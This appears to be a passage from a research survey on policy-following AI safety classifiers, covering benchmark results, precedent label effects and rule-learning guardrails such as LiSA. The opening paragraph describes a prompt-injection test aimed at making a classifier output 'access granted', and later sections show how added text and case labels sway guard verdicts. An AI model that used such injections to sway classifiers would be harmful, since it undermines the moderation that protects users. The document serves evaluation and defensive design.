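The content may also contain instructions aimed at the classifier. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message was designed to make the model write "access granted" against its instructions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, and both did worse than the models they were built from. The test involved chat rather than classification, but an operator should probably test the classifier on items that include a fake verdict. Such instructions can't control a plain vote over labels, although users can still reword an item so that it resembles safe cases.

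### The same image under different policies

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether verdicts change when the policy does. Both use images.

The first is SafeEditBench, which *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* introduced in March. The researchers used an image editor to remove only the offending detail from unsafe images, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled both versions under five policies, from one that allows everything to one that forbids showing a kiss. The benchmark averages a model's F1 scores across the policies, but uses accuracy for the policy that allows everything because no image is unsafe under it.

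Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, scored 48.7. Three specialised safety models scored lower, with LlavaGuard-7B at 44.2, QwenGuard-7B at 32.8 and Llama Guard at 22.7. The researchers' own model, SafeGuard-VL, scored 45.6 after reinforcement learning with written policies. Training on edited image pairs raised this to 49.4, which is 0.7 points above Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

F1 is a weak measure of adaptation because a model can score well under one policy without reading it. Under the strictest policy, 59% of the images are unsafe, so a model that flags everything gets an F1 of 74. GLM-4V-9B, another general-purpose model, scored 73 under that policy and 0 under the most permissive one, which suggests it flagged nearly every image under the strictest policy.

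*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) addressed this by measuring correct reversals. Its benchmark combines 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 test items. Three AI models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows real bloodshed or comes from a news report, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Fixed rules then turned the facts into labels. For example, a social media policy blocks real graphic violence except in news, historical records and combat sports. A school policy has no such exceptions, so a news photograph of a casualty should fail under it but pass under the social media policy.

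The measure, called the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of test items that show the same image but should get different verdicts. A pair counts only if the model gets both verdicts right. A model that never changes its verdict scores 0, and one that picks each verdict by coin toss scores about 25.

| Model | Type | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | trained on changing policies | 76.9 | 72.1 |
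| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | general | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | general | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | general | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | safety | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | general | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| SafeGuard-VL (reinforcement learning only) | safety | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | safety | 19.6 | 1.6 |

All six specialised safety models in the test did worse than random guessing, because they tended to give an image the same verdict whatever the policy. They include SafeGuard-VL, whose training was supposed to prevent this. People got about 89% of individual verdicts right, so the task is feasible.

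Song and colleagues built PolicyShiftGuard-7B by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. In the first, they shuffled the order and names of the policies so that the model couldn't rely on them. In the second, they showed it the same image under a policy that blocks it and one that allows it, and added a penalty:

max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(allowing policy)])

Here s is the model's score for "unsafe", and m is a margin. The penalty is zero only when the unsafe score is at least m higher under the blocking policy. Without this term, the F1 score fell from 72.9 after the first stage to 59.2 at the end, so more data alone didn't help. With the term, the final F1 score was 76.9.

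The second stage improved results on unfamiliar policies but worsened them on familiar ones. The Policy Shift Score rose from 57.5 to 70.4 on policies the model had never seen, and fell from 83.1 to 73.8 on those used in training. On the unfamiliar policies, Gemini gave the right verdict more often than PolicyShiftGuard-7B (78.3% against 69.9%), though it handled fewer reversals correctly. An operator who writes an unusual policy might therefore do about as well with a strong general model, if speed doesn't matter. Gemini took about six seconds per image, and PolicyShiftGuard-7B took about 0.16 seconds.

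Reasoning helps models without this training but makes them much slower. It raised the Policy Shift Score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, from 4.4 to 17.8, but increased the time per image from 0.09 to 20 seconds. When Song and colleagues trained their own model to reason before answering, its scores fell.

### When the model prefers its own policy

Text classifiers have a similar problem. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, on user prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, using an ordinary safety policy and two altered ones. One altered policy allowed any mention of self-harm and forbade any sexual content. The other forbade even neutral information about the sensitive topics in the policy. The models should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed about 5%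 on average.

Removing the ordinary policy from the prompt hardly affected accuracy, which suggests that the models were mostly applying what they had learned in training. They could follow a strange rule when it didn't conflict with that training. Given a policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, most of them classified texts about sport almost perfectly.

One easy remedy is to call the two labels "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". This more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed with the policy. But an operator would have to test it first, because it sometimes reduced accuracy. On chatbots' answers under the second altered policy, it lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe items and the accuracy on unsafe items) from 68% to 49%.

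The test may underestimate reasoning models. Every model had to answer without explaining and in at most 512 tokens, while OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends leaving plenty of room for reasoning. The problem was also smaller when the models judged chatbots' answers. With the usual labels, balanced accuracy on those answers fell by about four points under each altered policy, compared with 10 and 13 points on the prompts.

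Alloula and colleagues also added explanations to prompts that used slang or referred to events after July 2024, which raised the average F1 score by 0.06. A definition of a new code word is therefore worth adding to a written policy, much as an operator would add a case to a library.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, deleted the rule that each unsafe item broke and kept the others, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, switched its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% with reasoning. DynaGuard-8B switched only 36% of the time, although its developers designed it to apply policies that users supply. Experience of reading policies is evidently not enough to make a model respond when a policy changes. The matched pairs in PolicyShiftGuard's training probably worked because only the policy differed within each pair, so the model had to use it.

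Class-RAG's model also kept blocking prompts whose nearest examples were now labelled safe. A written policy doesn't avoid this problem, because the model can also fail to follow written rules.

### Wording and borderline items

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested how much a policy's phrasing affects verdicts on AI outputs, in this case records of what AI agents had done. They rewrote a policy by restructuring sentences, replacing words with synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front, and three annotators agreed that the rewrites kept its meaning. Because a model can give different verdicts on the same prompt, they ran each original prompt three times and subtracted the disagreement between those runs. In a separate test, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed.

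| Model | Identical prompt | Same meaning, beyond that baseline | Exceptions moved, beyond that baseline | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

In Weng and colleagues' tests, switching to the lenient policy had a far larger effect than any rewording. Their results therefore don't support their conclusion that the models respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. GPT-5.6-sol, by far the largest model tested, showed no effect of rewording. This suggests that better models may largely solve the problem of sensitivity to wording, though one large model isn't much evidence.

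Disagreement between identical runs may last longer. For GPT-5.6-sol, 6.3% of pairs of identical runs gave different verdicts, even at the setting meant to make answers repeatable. This supports Lu and colleagues' complaint that a policy-reading model can give two answers to the same question. An operator could take the majority verdict from several runs, but would have to pay for each one.

Verdicts changed on clear-cut items as well as borderline ones. Depending on the model, between 18% and 43% of all the changes happened on clear-cut items after a rewrite that kept the policy's meaning. Changes spread evenly over the test would have given about 30%, because half of the items were clear-cut and three of the five kinds of rewrite kept the meaning. Only GPT-5.4-mini, at 18%, fell well below that. An operator who asks a model to flag unclear items for a person to review will therefore miss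 some unstable verdicts. Running the model twice on a sample would be a useful check.

### Vague terms and long policies

The switch from the strict to the lenient policy also shows that models apply vague terms differently. The strict policy counted "any violation", for example, while the lenient one counted only "clear and significant violations". Of the 516 verdicts that changed, 515 changed in the intended direction, from unsafe to safe. But Claude Haiku changed 32% of its verdicts and DeepSeek 71%, on the same number of items from the same dataset. Part of this gap may come from how many items each model flagged at first, but replacing the model can still change what "significant" means in practice without any edit to the policy.

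OpenAI's guide tells operators to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually". This is good advice but hard to follow completely. The guide's own sample policy defines spam partly as "low-value promotional content", and people could easily disagree about which content is low-value.

The guide reports that gpt-oss-safeguard gives reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens but seems to work best with 400 to 600. Adding more policies to the same prompt slightly reduces accuracy. An operator with ten policies could check each item against one policy at a time, but this would take ten runs per item. The order of the rules can also affect accuracy. When Li and colleagues shuffled them, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%.

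Li and colleagues designed their own model, LPG, to get the benefits of reasoning without the delay. It replaces the written argument with ten internal steps that produce no text, then lists the rules the item breaks. It averaged 84.5% accuracy and ran about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with reasoning.

### Adding an exemption for news reporting

Suppose a chatbot's operator has forbidden graphic descriptions of real violence and now wants to allow them in news reporting. The operator could add this sentence to the policy the classifier reads: "Descriptions of real violence are allowed in news reporting, unless they praise the attackers or would help someone copy the attack." OpenAI's guide has a similar exemption in a sample policy on dangerous activities for teenagers. Its single line allows news reporting that leaves out details a reader could copy, and gives an example.

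The sentence exempting news reporting applies immediately to bombings, stabbings, wars and kinds of violence that nobody anticipated. The operator would still have to test it on labelled items, including propaganda written as news. If the classifier correctly allowed 180 of 200 news reports, the true rate would probably be between 86% and 94%. The test could reveal that the model fails to apply the exemption because of its safety training, or that the new sentence changes unrelated verdicts. Someone would also have to decide whether "news reporting" covers an eyewitness's blog or an invented news story that a user requests.

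Suppose a case library holds 40,000 cases, 3,000 of which involve violence. If a search finds them all, checking them at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours. Suppose the reviewers find 200 news reports and relabel them as safe. This may not be enough, because encoders group texts largely by subject. The five nearest cases to a report about a stabbing might be one other news report and four boasts or threats about stabbings, so the majority vote would wrongly label the report as forbidden. The exemption covers news reports about every kind of violence, so the library needs examples for each kind, together with similar texts that should stay forbidden. The operator may have to collect or write many of these.

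The reviewers would also need the exemption in writing, as the moderators did in the CaseLaw experiment, where relabelling kept accuracy close to its earlier level. For this edit, using the written policy is clearly less work than relabelling, provided the model follows it.

The relabelled library has some advantages over a model that reads the policy. If the verdict is a majority vote of the retrieved cases' labels, it follows the new labels even when safety training would lead a language model to a different verdict. And once someone has labelled the eyewitness's blog, similar blogs will tend to get the same verdict, whereas a policy-reading model has to interpret "news reporting" again each time.

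No published experiment seems to have made the same policy change both by relabelling examples and by editing the written policy, then compared the results. PolicyShiftGuard's benchmark would be a good starting point because it already has violence policies with and without a news exemption and records which images come from news reports. A researcher could relabel a library of images according to the same rules, give the written exemption to a policy-reading model, and measure how many decisions each method correctly reversed and how many hours of work it took.

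## How retrieved cases sway a language model's verdict

An operator can also give a language model both the written policy and retrieved cases, so that the model bases its verdict on the rules and uses the cases to help apply them. Mazzoni and Failla found that adding similar cases to the rules made one of their two models considerably more accurate. But accuracy doesn't show how the cases changed the verdicts, and even a correctly labelled case can push the model towards the wrong verdict.

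Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested this by changing a precedent's facts and its recorded decision separately. The items were requests, such as for refunds or insurance payments, not user posts or AI outputs. The task resembles moderation in that a model applies written rules to an item and picks one of two verdicts, here APPROVE or DENY.

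### A refund request on Steam

In one request to Steam, an online shop for video games, a customer wants a refund for a survival game because an update removed the co-operative mode that the shop had advertised. The customer bought the game nine days ago and has played it for three hours. Steam's policy, as the researchers paraphrase it, guarantees a refund to customers who ask within 14 days of purchase and have played for less than two hours. Customers outside those limits can still ask, and Steam reviews their requests without promising a refund.

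The model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, read the rules, the request and three past cases. Each case copied the request but changed a few details so that the customer no longer deserved a refund. The first customer had bought in-game currency, which the rules exclude. The second had been banned from the game for cheating, and the third had owned the game for 200 days and played it for 120 hours. Between versions, the researchers changed only the decision recorded under each case, and they ran each version six times.

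| What the model saw | Approvals out of 6 |
|---|---|
| No past cases | 1 |
| Three cases labelled DENY | 0 |
| The same cases labelled APPROVE | 6 |
| The same cases without labels | 0 |

DeepSeek followed the APPROVE labels even though they were wrong and the prompt instructed it to decide by applying the written criteria to the facts. In one run, it cited "similar past cases" as part of its justification for the refund.

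### The label effect and the facts effect

The full experiment used 65 requests under paraphrases of nine public policies, including those of Steam, Airbnb, eBay and Apple. One of the researchers wrote 310 candidate requests, and the team kept as "borderline" those that DeepSeek approved in one, two or three of four tries without any precedents. Each request had two sets of three near-copies, one that deserved approval under the rules and one that deserved denial. The researchers showed the model each set with APPROVE labels, with DENY labels and without labels.

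The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request, in percent. Without precedents, it approved 55.1%.

| Labels on the precedents | Precedents that deserve approval | Precedents that deserve denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1 | 73.6 |
| None | 33.1 | 59.2 |
| DENY | 5.6 | 28.7 |

The label effect is the change in approval when the labels switch from DENY to APPROVE, averaged over the two columns:

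[(44.1 − 5.6) + (73.6 − 28.7)] / 2 = 41.7 points

The facts effect is the difference between the columns when the precedents have no labels. It is −26.2 points (−26.1 from the table's rounded figures), which means DeepSeek approved a request less often after reading about similar requests that deserved approval.

Both effects differ clearly from zero, with 95% intervals of 31 to 52 points for labels and −40 to −13 for facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern on these requests, with a label effect of 32.7 points and a facts effect of −21.0. On 34 other requests, under the policies of six invented organisations, the label effect was 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced its label effect on those 34 requests from 55 points to 38. Part of that drop may have occurred because reasoning made the model stricter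 in general, since it approved far fewer requests even without precedents.

According to the table, showing a model correctly approved cases can make it approve less often. Suppose a refund desk thinks its model is too strict and shows it three near-identical requests that staff rightly approved. Approval would fall from 55.1% to 44.1%, because the facts of those requests lower it by more than the correct labels raise it. Correctly labelled denials would lower it even more, to 28.7%. Approval is still 15 points higher with the rightly approved cases than with the rightly denied ones, but this gap is much smaller than the label effect alone would suggest.

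DENY labels also had more influence than APPROVE labels. Compared with the same precedents without labels, APPROVE labels raised approval by about 13 points on average and DENY labels lowered it by 29. This looks like the imbalance Chen and colleagues found when they reversed Class-RAG's labels, where it was much easier to make the classifier stricter than more lenient. They attributed this to the model's safety training, but that seems an unlikely cause with refund requests, so a more general tendency may be partly responsible.

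Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, found a similar tendency without retrieval. Twelve models judged a series of items in one conversation, and a history of mostly "no" answers shifted the next verdict about one and a half times as much as one of mostly "yes" answers. The average shift was only about five percentage points, and for content moderation it was barely distinguishable from zero. But the shift was roughly twice as large on items the model was unsure about, so it seems sensible to start a new conversation for each item.

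### Is the facts effect a mistake?

The facts effect might be a useful correction. If approvable precedents highlight a condition that the new request doesn't meet, the model should approve less often.

To check this, three people judged 40 of the public-policy requests from the written rules alone, without seeing any labels, and agreed on an answer for each. They would approve 19 and deny 20, and the last one didn't contain enough information to decide. A pure correction should lower approval mainly on the requests that people would deny. But the facts effect was −23.3 points on those requests and −24.6 points on the ones that people would approve.

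The effect also moves DeepSeek away from the human answer on requests that deserve approval, so it isn't only a correction. Whether it is equally strong on both kinds of request is much less certain, because with about 20 in each group, the interval for the difference runs from −25 to +24 points.

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, which they call discriminative inference, is that the model works out what the new request lacks. In the Steam example, the approvable near-copies differ from the request only in playing time, so its three hours stand out against their 40 to 90 minutes. This is a reasonable way to read precedents, but the policy allows refunds above two hours, so the lack of a short playing time needn't be decisive. The second explanation is a contrast bias, in which strong cases make the model judge the new request more strictly, as an examiner might give an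 average answer a lower mark after reading several excellent ones.

Both explanations predict the result of the human check. The first does so because the model may count a missing condition against the request whether or not the rules make it decisive. To tell the explanations apart, Yao and colleagues would need precedents that deserve approval on grounds unrelated to anything the new request is missing. If approval still fell, that would suggest a contrast bias. Their closest test used precedents written for a different request, but for 61 of the 65 requests, at least one approvable precedent relied on a rule that the request's own near-copies also used. The remaining four requests are far too few for a conclusion. Precedents with unrelated grounds for approval may also be hard to find, since an approvable case will usually meet some condition that a borderline request doesn't clearly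 meet.

Earlier work on search engines found an effect in the same direction. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, asked language models to score how well documents answered a query. The models generally scored the same document lower when it followed highly relevant documents than when it followed irrelevant ones, although one of the four models did the opposite in one setting. This doesn't settle the question either, because the models could also see from the highly relevant documents what the others lacked.

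The two explanations call for different remedies. If the model is inferring what a request lacks, stating more clearly which conditions are decisive might help. If strong cases raise the model's threshold, clearer wording would probably do little, and the classifier's operator would do better to change which cases the model sees.

### How similar the cases have to be

In another run, DeepSeek saw near-copies of either the request it was judging or a different request under the same policy. The different request's near-copies were still relevant.

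| | Own near-copies | Another request's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Label effect | +42.7 | +9.0 |
| Facts effect | −29.0 | −22.3 |

When the retrieved cases were merely related to the request, the label effect shrank by almost four-fifths, and its interval (0 to 16.5 points) reaches zero. The facts effect stayed large, so the facts of such cases may influence the verdict more than their labels do. Similarity may not explain the whole drop in the label effect, because the two sets of cases also relied on different rules. The drop was also smaller on the invented policies, where clear cases that weren't copies of the request still gave label effects of 15 to 23 points.

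Older experiments also found that an example's label matters most when the example is nearly a copy of the new item. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported that replacing the correct labels on a model's examples with random ones hardly reduced its accuracy, which suggested that models mainly learn the format of the task from examples. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) found that this held for examples picked at random but not for the ones most similar to the new item. When the examples included an exact copy of the customer review being classified, with the wrong label, two early language models repeated that label 74% and 82% of the time. A case library always retrieves the most similar examples, which are the ones where wrong labels do the most damage.

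Yao and colleagues found a weaker label effect, only 4.0 points, on 72 requests that weren't borderline, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied. This is limited evidence that firmer decisions resist labels, because these requests had no near-copies of their own. The model saw another request's cases instead, and those had little effect even on borderline requests (11.5 points in the same test). Luna's results suggest that near-copies can also overturn firmer decisions. On 45 public-policy requests that Luna decided the same way all six times without precedents, labels on near-copies moved approval by 27 points.

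Precedents can also help with clear-cut requests. The researchers wrote 24 such requests, each of which depended on one step of arithmetic, such as counting days against a 14-day limit. DeepSeek was right 80% of the time without precedents, 94% with correctly labelled precedents and 81% with wrongly labelled ones. The last two figures don't differ significantly, so it is unclear how much the labels contributed.

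How much this matters in practice depends on how often a library contains near-copies. Yao and colleagues wrote their near-copies for the experiment and haven't tested precedents from a real stream of requests. A moderation library could easily contain many near-copies, since spammers and scammers reuse their texts.

### Changing the rules but not the labels

An operator whose model reads a written policy might hope that, once the policy is edited, the model will disregard old cases that conflict with it. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, where models sorted each political text into a category using written definitions and labelled examples of similar texts.

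In a dataset of reports of political violence in Pakistan, the researchers swapped the definitions of "assassination" and "terrorism". When the examples kept their old labels, Mistral-7B had an F1 score of 0.37 under the new definitions. Relabelling the examples to match raised the score to 0.74. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, improved from 0.39 to 0.79.

Swapping the meanings of two words is odder than most policy changes, and the models had presumably learned the usual meanings in training. They might follow a sensible new exemption more easily. Still, anyone who adds retrieved cases to a policy-reading classifier will probably have to relabel them after each policy change, which removes much of the convenience of changing the policy by editing a sentence.

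Showing the cases without labels would avoid outdated labels, but the facts of the cases would still sway the verdict. It can also make a model perform worse. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which tested the detection of illicit promotion such as advertisements for pornography and gambling, a Mistral model did worse with 32 unlabelled examples than with none.

### When similar cases cause false alarms

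The most similar cases aren't always the best ones to show. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave ten models examples of posts that the social network Bluesky had moderated, with ten examples for each type of violation and ten safe posts. They compared three ways of choosing the violating examples and measured how often the models flagged safe posts from a random sample of the network:

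| Choice of violating examples | Safe posts flagged |
|---|---|
| Typical of each violation | 13.6% |
| Picked at random | 17.2% |
| Most similar to the new post | 28.7% |

Many of the extra false alarms were posts that the models wrongly labelled as rude. Majumdar and colleagues suspect that similar examples led the models to match superficial features, such as individual words. The choice of safe examples probably made this worse. These examples came from the accounts of news media, governments and other organisations, and the researchers don't describe searching for the ones closest to the new post. A harmless joke with a swear word in it would therefore appear next to similar rude posts but dissimilar safe ones. Class-RAG avoids this by retrieving the nearest safe cases as well as the nearest unsafe ones.

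Some of the examples were probably also mislabelled. When the researchers reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated, they judged about 16% of them safe. A wrong label does more harm when the example is similar to the post being classified, as the experiments with near-copies showed.

### Harmless documents can change a verdict

Added text can change a verdict even when it contains no cases. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models prompted to act as guards. Each guard judged 6,795 harmful user requests with and without five Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had found for the request. The guards also judged about 54,000 chatbot replies, again with and without the passages.

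The passages were harmless and didn't change what the user asked or what the chatbot replied, so the verdicts should have stayed the same. Verdicts on requests changed in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from about 3% for the most stable guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. Verdicts on replies changed in 8.4% of cases, with a range of 5% to 15%. Of the changed verdicts on requests, 72% went from correct to wrong, as did 64% of the 150 changed verdicts on replies that the researchers checked by hand.

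Those last two figures are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because if a guard is usually right, even random changes will mostly affect correct verdicts. Better evidence comes from 1,569 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. About 14% of the verdicts on these requests changed, and two-thirds of those changes were corrections from "unsafe" to "safe". Verdicts on harmful requests also changed mainly to "safe", so the passages seem to have made the guards more lenient about requests in general. The verdicts on replies showed no such pattern, as the changes that She and colleagues checked went in both directions almost equally.

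A single passage caused most of the changes, so the length of the text isn't the main problem. Its subject isn't either. With random passages instead of relevant ones, four of the five guards changed somewhat fewer verdicts on replies, but two guards changed more on requests. Telling the guards to ignore the passages reduced the changes only modestly. Having the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer also had a modest effect, reducing changes by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 on replies.

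This result may partly explain why Class-RAG did worse with irrelevant cases than with none, although these guard models were given encyclopedia passages rather than labelled cases and, unlike Class-RAG's model, weren't trained to read cases.

### Consequences for reasoning by analogy

Analogical generalisation applies the verdict from past cases to a new case that resembles them in some respect. In a plain vote, a retrieved case always counts towards the verdict it records. A language model that reads the case may treat its label as an instruction, compare the new item unfavourably with the facts of the past case, or react to irrelevant text. These influences can work against each other, so retrieved cases can make verdicts worse even when every label is correct. Yao and colleagues also tried having a model recheck stored labels, but even a perfect check would not remove the influence of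 the facts in those cases.

An operator can measure these influences by having the model judge items with known answers under four conditions: with no cases, with unlabelled cases, with correctly labelled cases and with the labels reversed. If the model is no more accurate with correctly labelled cases than with none, the library isn't helping. If reversing the labels changes many verdicts on clear-cut items, the model is relying on the labels more than on the policy. It is best to report separate results for items that have near-copies in the library, since an average over all items could hide a strong effect on those few.

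On two of their three datasets, Mishra and colleagues found that a plain vote of the retrieved examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement Mistral gained from seeing the same examples. Mistral's advantage over the vote was greatest where the leading labels had similar support. When all the retrieved labels agreed, the vote did at least as well as Mistral. This is another reason to let a vote decide such items, which would also avoid the facts effect.

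For the remaining items, showing the model cases with both verdicts may help. When Yao and colleagues measured the label effect, all three cases in each prompt had the same label, so their results don't show what happens when near-copies have different labels. *Contrast Matters* (2026) offers some indirect support, finding that models trained only with similar examples in their prompts copied labels more blindly than models whose training included contrasting examples. In the refund example, an approved request with an hour and a half of play and a denied one with 120 hours would at least show the model that the new request lies between them.

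## Deriving rules from cases and combining the two

When a language model reads past cases, both their facts and their labels can sway its verdict. An operator could try to avoid the influence of the facts by having a model summarise the cases as a rule and showing the classifier the rule instead. A rule might also cover new items that aren't close to any stored case. But a rule drawn from a handful of cases can easily be too broad, and the classifier will then misclassify many items.

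### LiSA: rules from reported mistakes

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that tries to limit this risk. The system guards AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as sending messages. A small language model with fixed weights reads a description of an action and allows or refuses it. Users report some of its mistakes, with the right answers.

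Once a day, a larger model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) turns the new reports into at most three general rules, each recommending one of the two verdicts. One rule from the experiments allows people in confidential jobs to share public or general information, such as the schedule of an event, as long as they disclose nothing protected. LiSA merges rules with similar embeddings to avoid collecting many versions of the same rule.

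A broad rule will sometimes cover cases that deserve opposite verdicts. LiSA therefore groups similar reported cases and, when a group contains both allowed and refused cases, adds narrower local rules that list the features that differ between the two. For example, one group concerned telling someone that a man named Ben had attended a public lecture. The allowed cases mostly involved public lectures and interfaith dialogue, while the refused ones mostly involved fringe groups with radical beliefs.

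A fixed procedure picks out these features, and it has no way to separate the ones that matter from the ones that don't. For the group about Ben, it also listed as decisive that Emily "expressed concern" in some cases while Sarah "shared her growing fears" in others, a difference no sensible policy would depend on. When each side has only a few cases, many accidental differences will look decisive.

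Kim and colleagues also calculate how much local rules can improve accuracy at most. If a broad rule covers a share p of all items and is wrong about a share m of those, local rules can prevent errors on at most p × m of all items. For example, they can add up to three percentage points of accuracy when the broad rule covers 10% of items and is wrong about 30% of them, but only one point when it covers 20% and is wrong about 5%.

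For each new action, LiSA retrieves up to two broad rules and two local ones. Its prompt also has a place for similar past cases with their outcomes, so the model can use rules and cases together. The model must state whether each one applies before it gives a verdict.

### How much evidence a rule needs

LiSA shows the model a broad rule only when enough evidence supports it. It counts the reports that agree with the rule's verdict (support, s) and those that disagree (contradictions, c), and calculates

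confidence = δ-quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The Beta distribution describes how accurate the rule might really be, starting from the assumption that every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The δ-quantile is the value that the true accuracy has only a probability δ of falling below, so a small δ gives a cautious estimate. If there are no contradictions, the formula simplifies to δ^(1/(s + 1)):

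| Confirmations, with no contradictions | Confidence at the 10% quantile | Confidence at the 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Every rule in the table has been right each time, but rules with more evidence score higher. Kim and colleagues use the 5% quantile and require a confidence of 0.55. A rule therefore needs five confirmations if nothing contradicts it, about seven if there is one contradiction, and about 15 if there are five. Local rules are exempt from this test because they exist only where the evidence is divided.

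The formula is reasonable, but the counts used in it are doubtful. LiSA treats all of a day's reports as one group. For each new rule, it counts every report whose label matches the rule's recommendation as support, even if the report concerns something else. If seven of the day's eight reports say that the guardrail should have allowed an action, every new rule that recommends allowing starts with seven confirmations and one contradiction, which is just enough to pass.

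The rule about confidential jobs ended up with 170 confirmations and two contradictions. It came from a simulated stream of at most 500 scenarios, and the guardrail presumably judged most of those correctly, so LiSA probably counted some reports several times when it merged similar rules and added up their counts.

Large counts also make a rule slow to respond to a new policy. Suppose the operator decides that people in confidential jobs may no longer share even public information. The old rule would need roughly 110 more contradictions before its confidence fell below 0.55. The operator could delete the rule instead, which is much easier than finding and relabelling every case behind it. But LiSA rebuilds its rules from stored reports and earlier drafts, so the operator would also have to remove the outdated reports and drafts. Kim and colleagues never changed the policy during their tests.

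### Rules against raw cases

The tests used three benchmarks of written scenarios. Most scenarios in PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ concern whether sharing certain information is appropriate in a given situation, and AgentHarm covers harmful behaviour by AI agents. The guardrail judged 50 scenarios a day for ten days on the privacy benchmarks, and 60 a day for five days on AgentHarm. It received corrections for its mistakes at the end of each day, and the researchers measured its performance on separate scenarios.

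LiSA scored highest on all three benchmarks, whether the guardrail was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the Gemini guardrail's final F1 score, averaged over the benchmarks. For the last two columns, the researchers flipped a random share of the reported labels.

| What the guardrail learns from | Correct labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
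| A safety checklist (AGrail) | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Similar past cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

With correct labels, broad rules beat raw cases by 4.5 points. With 20% of the labels flipped, the rules lost almost eight points and fell slightly below raw cases, which lost fewer than three. A wrong label on a stored case affects only similar items, but a rule written from that case can spread the error much further. LiSA also lost more than raw cases did, at 4.5 points, but it stayed well ahead.

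Local rules help even when all the labels are correct, whereas the confidence test helps mainly when some are wrong. With correct labels, removing the local rules lowered LiSA's score from 0.962 to 0.931, and removing the confidence test lowered it only to 0.959. With 20% of labels flipped, LiSA scored 0.854 without the confidence test, about the same as broad rules alone. A simpler test of each rule's observed accuracy, s/(s + c), raised the score to 0.883, and the Beta formula raised it to 0.917. The test evidently works against random errors despite the doubtful counts. It would probably work less well against users who share a prejudice or coordinate false reports, because their errors would confirm one another.

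The comparison doesn't show that rules would beat a large case library. Synapse stored only the guardrail's reported mistakes, probably no more than a hundred or so in each run, while CaseLaw's accuracy was still rising at 40,000 cases. The result is more relevant to an operator who hears about a few errors a day than to a platform with years of labelled decisions.

The model that writes the rules also has to be strong. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote them instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, LiSA's score fell to 0.915, lower than ReasoningBank's score with rules written by Pro. The rule-writing model runs only once a day, so paying for a strong one seems worthwhile.

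### Rules that a program can check

LiSA's rules are ordinary sentences, so a program can't reliably tell whether two of them conflict. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by writing rules as conditions on a fixed set of fields. For example, one rule refuses any action in which the data is confidential and the recipient is outside the organisation. A program rejects any set of rules in which two could give opposite verdicts on the same action. A rule with no contradictions needs 13 confirmations before it takes effect.

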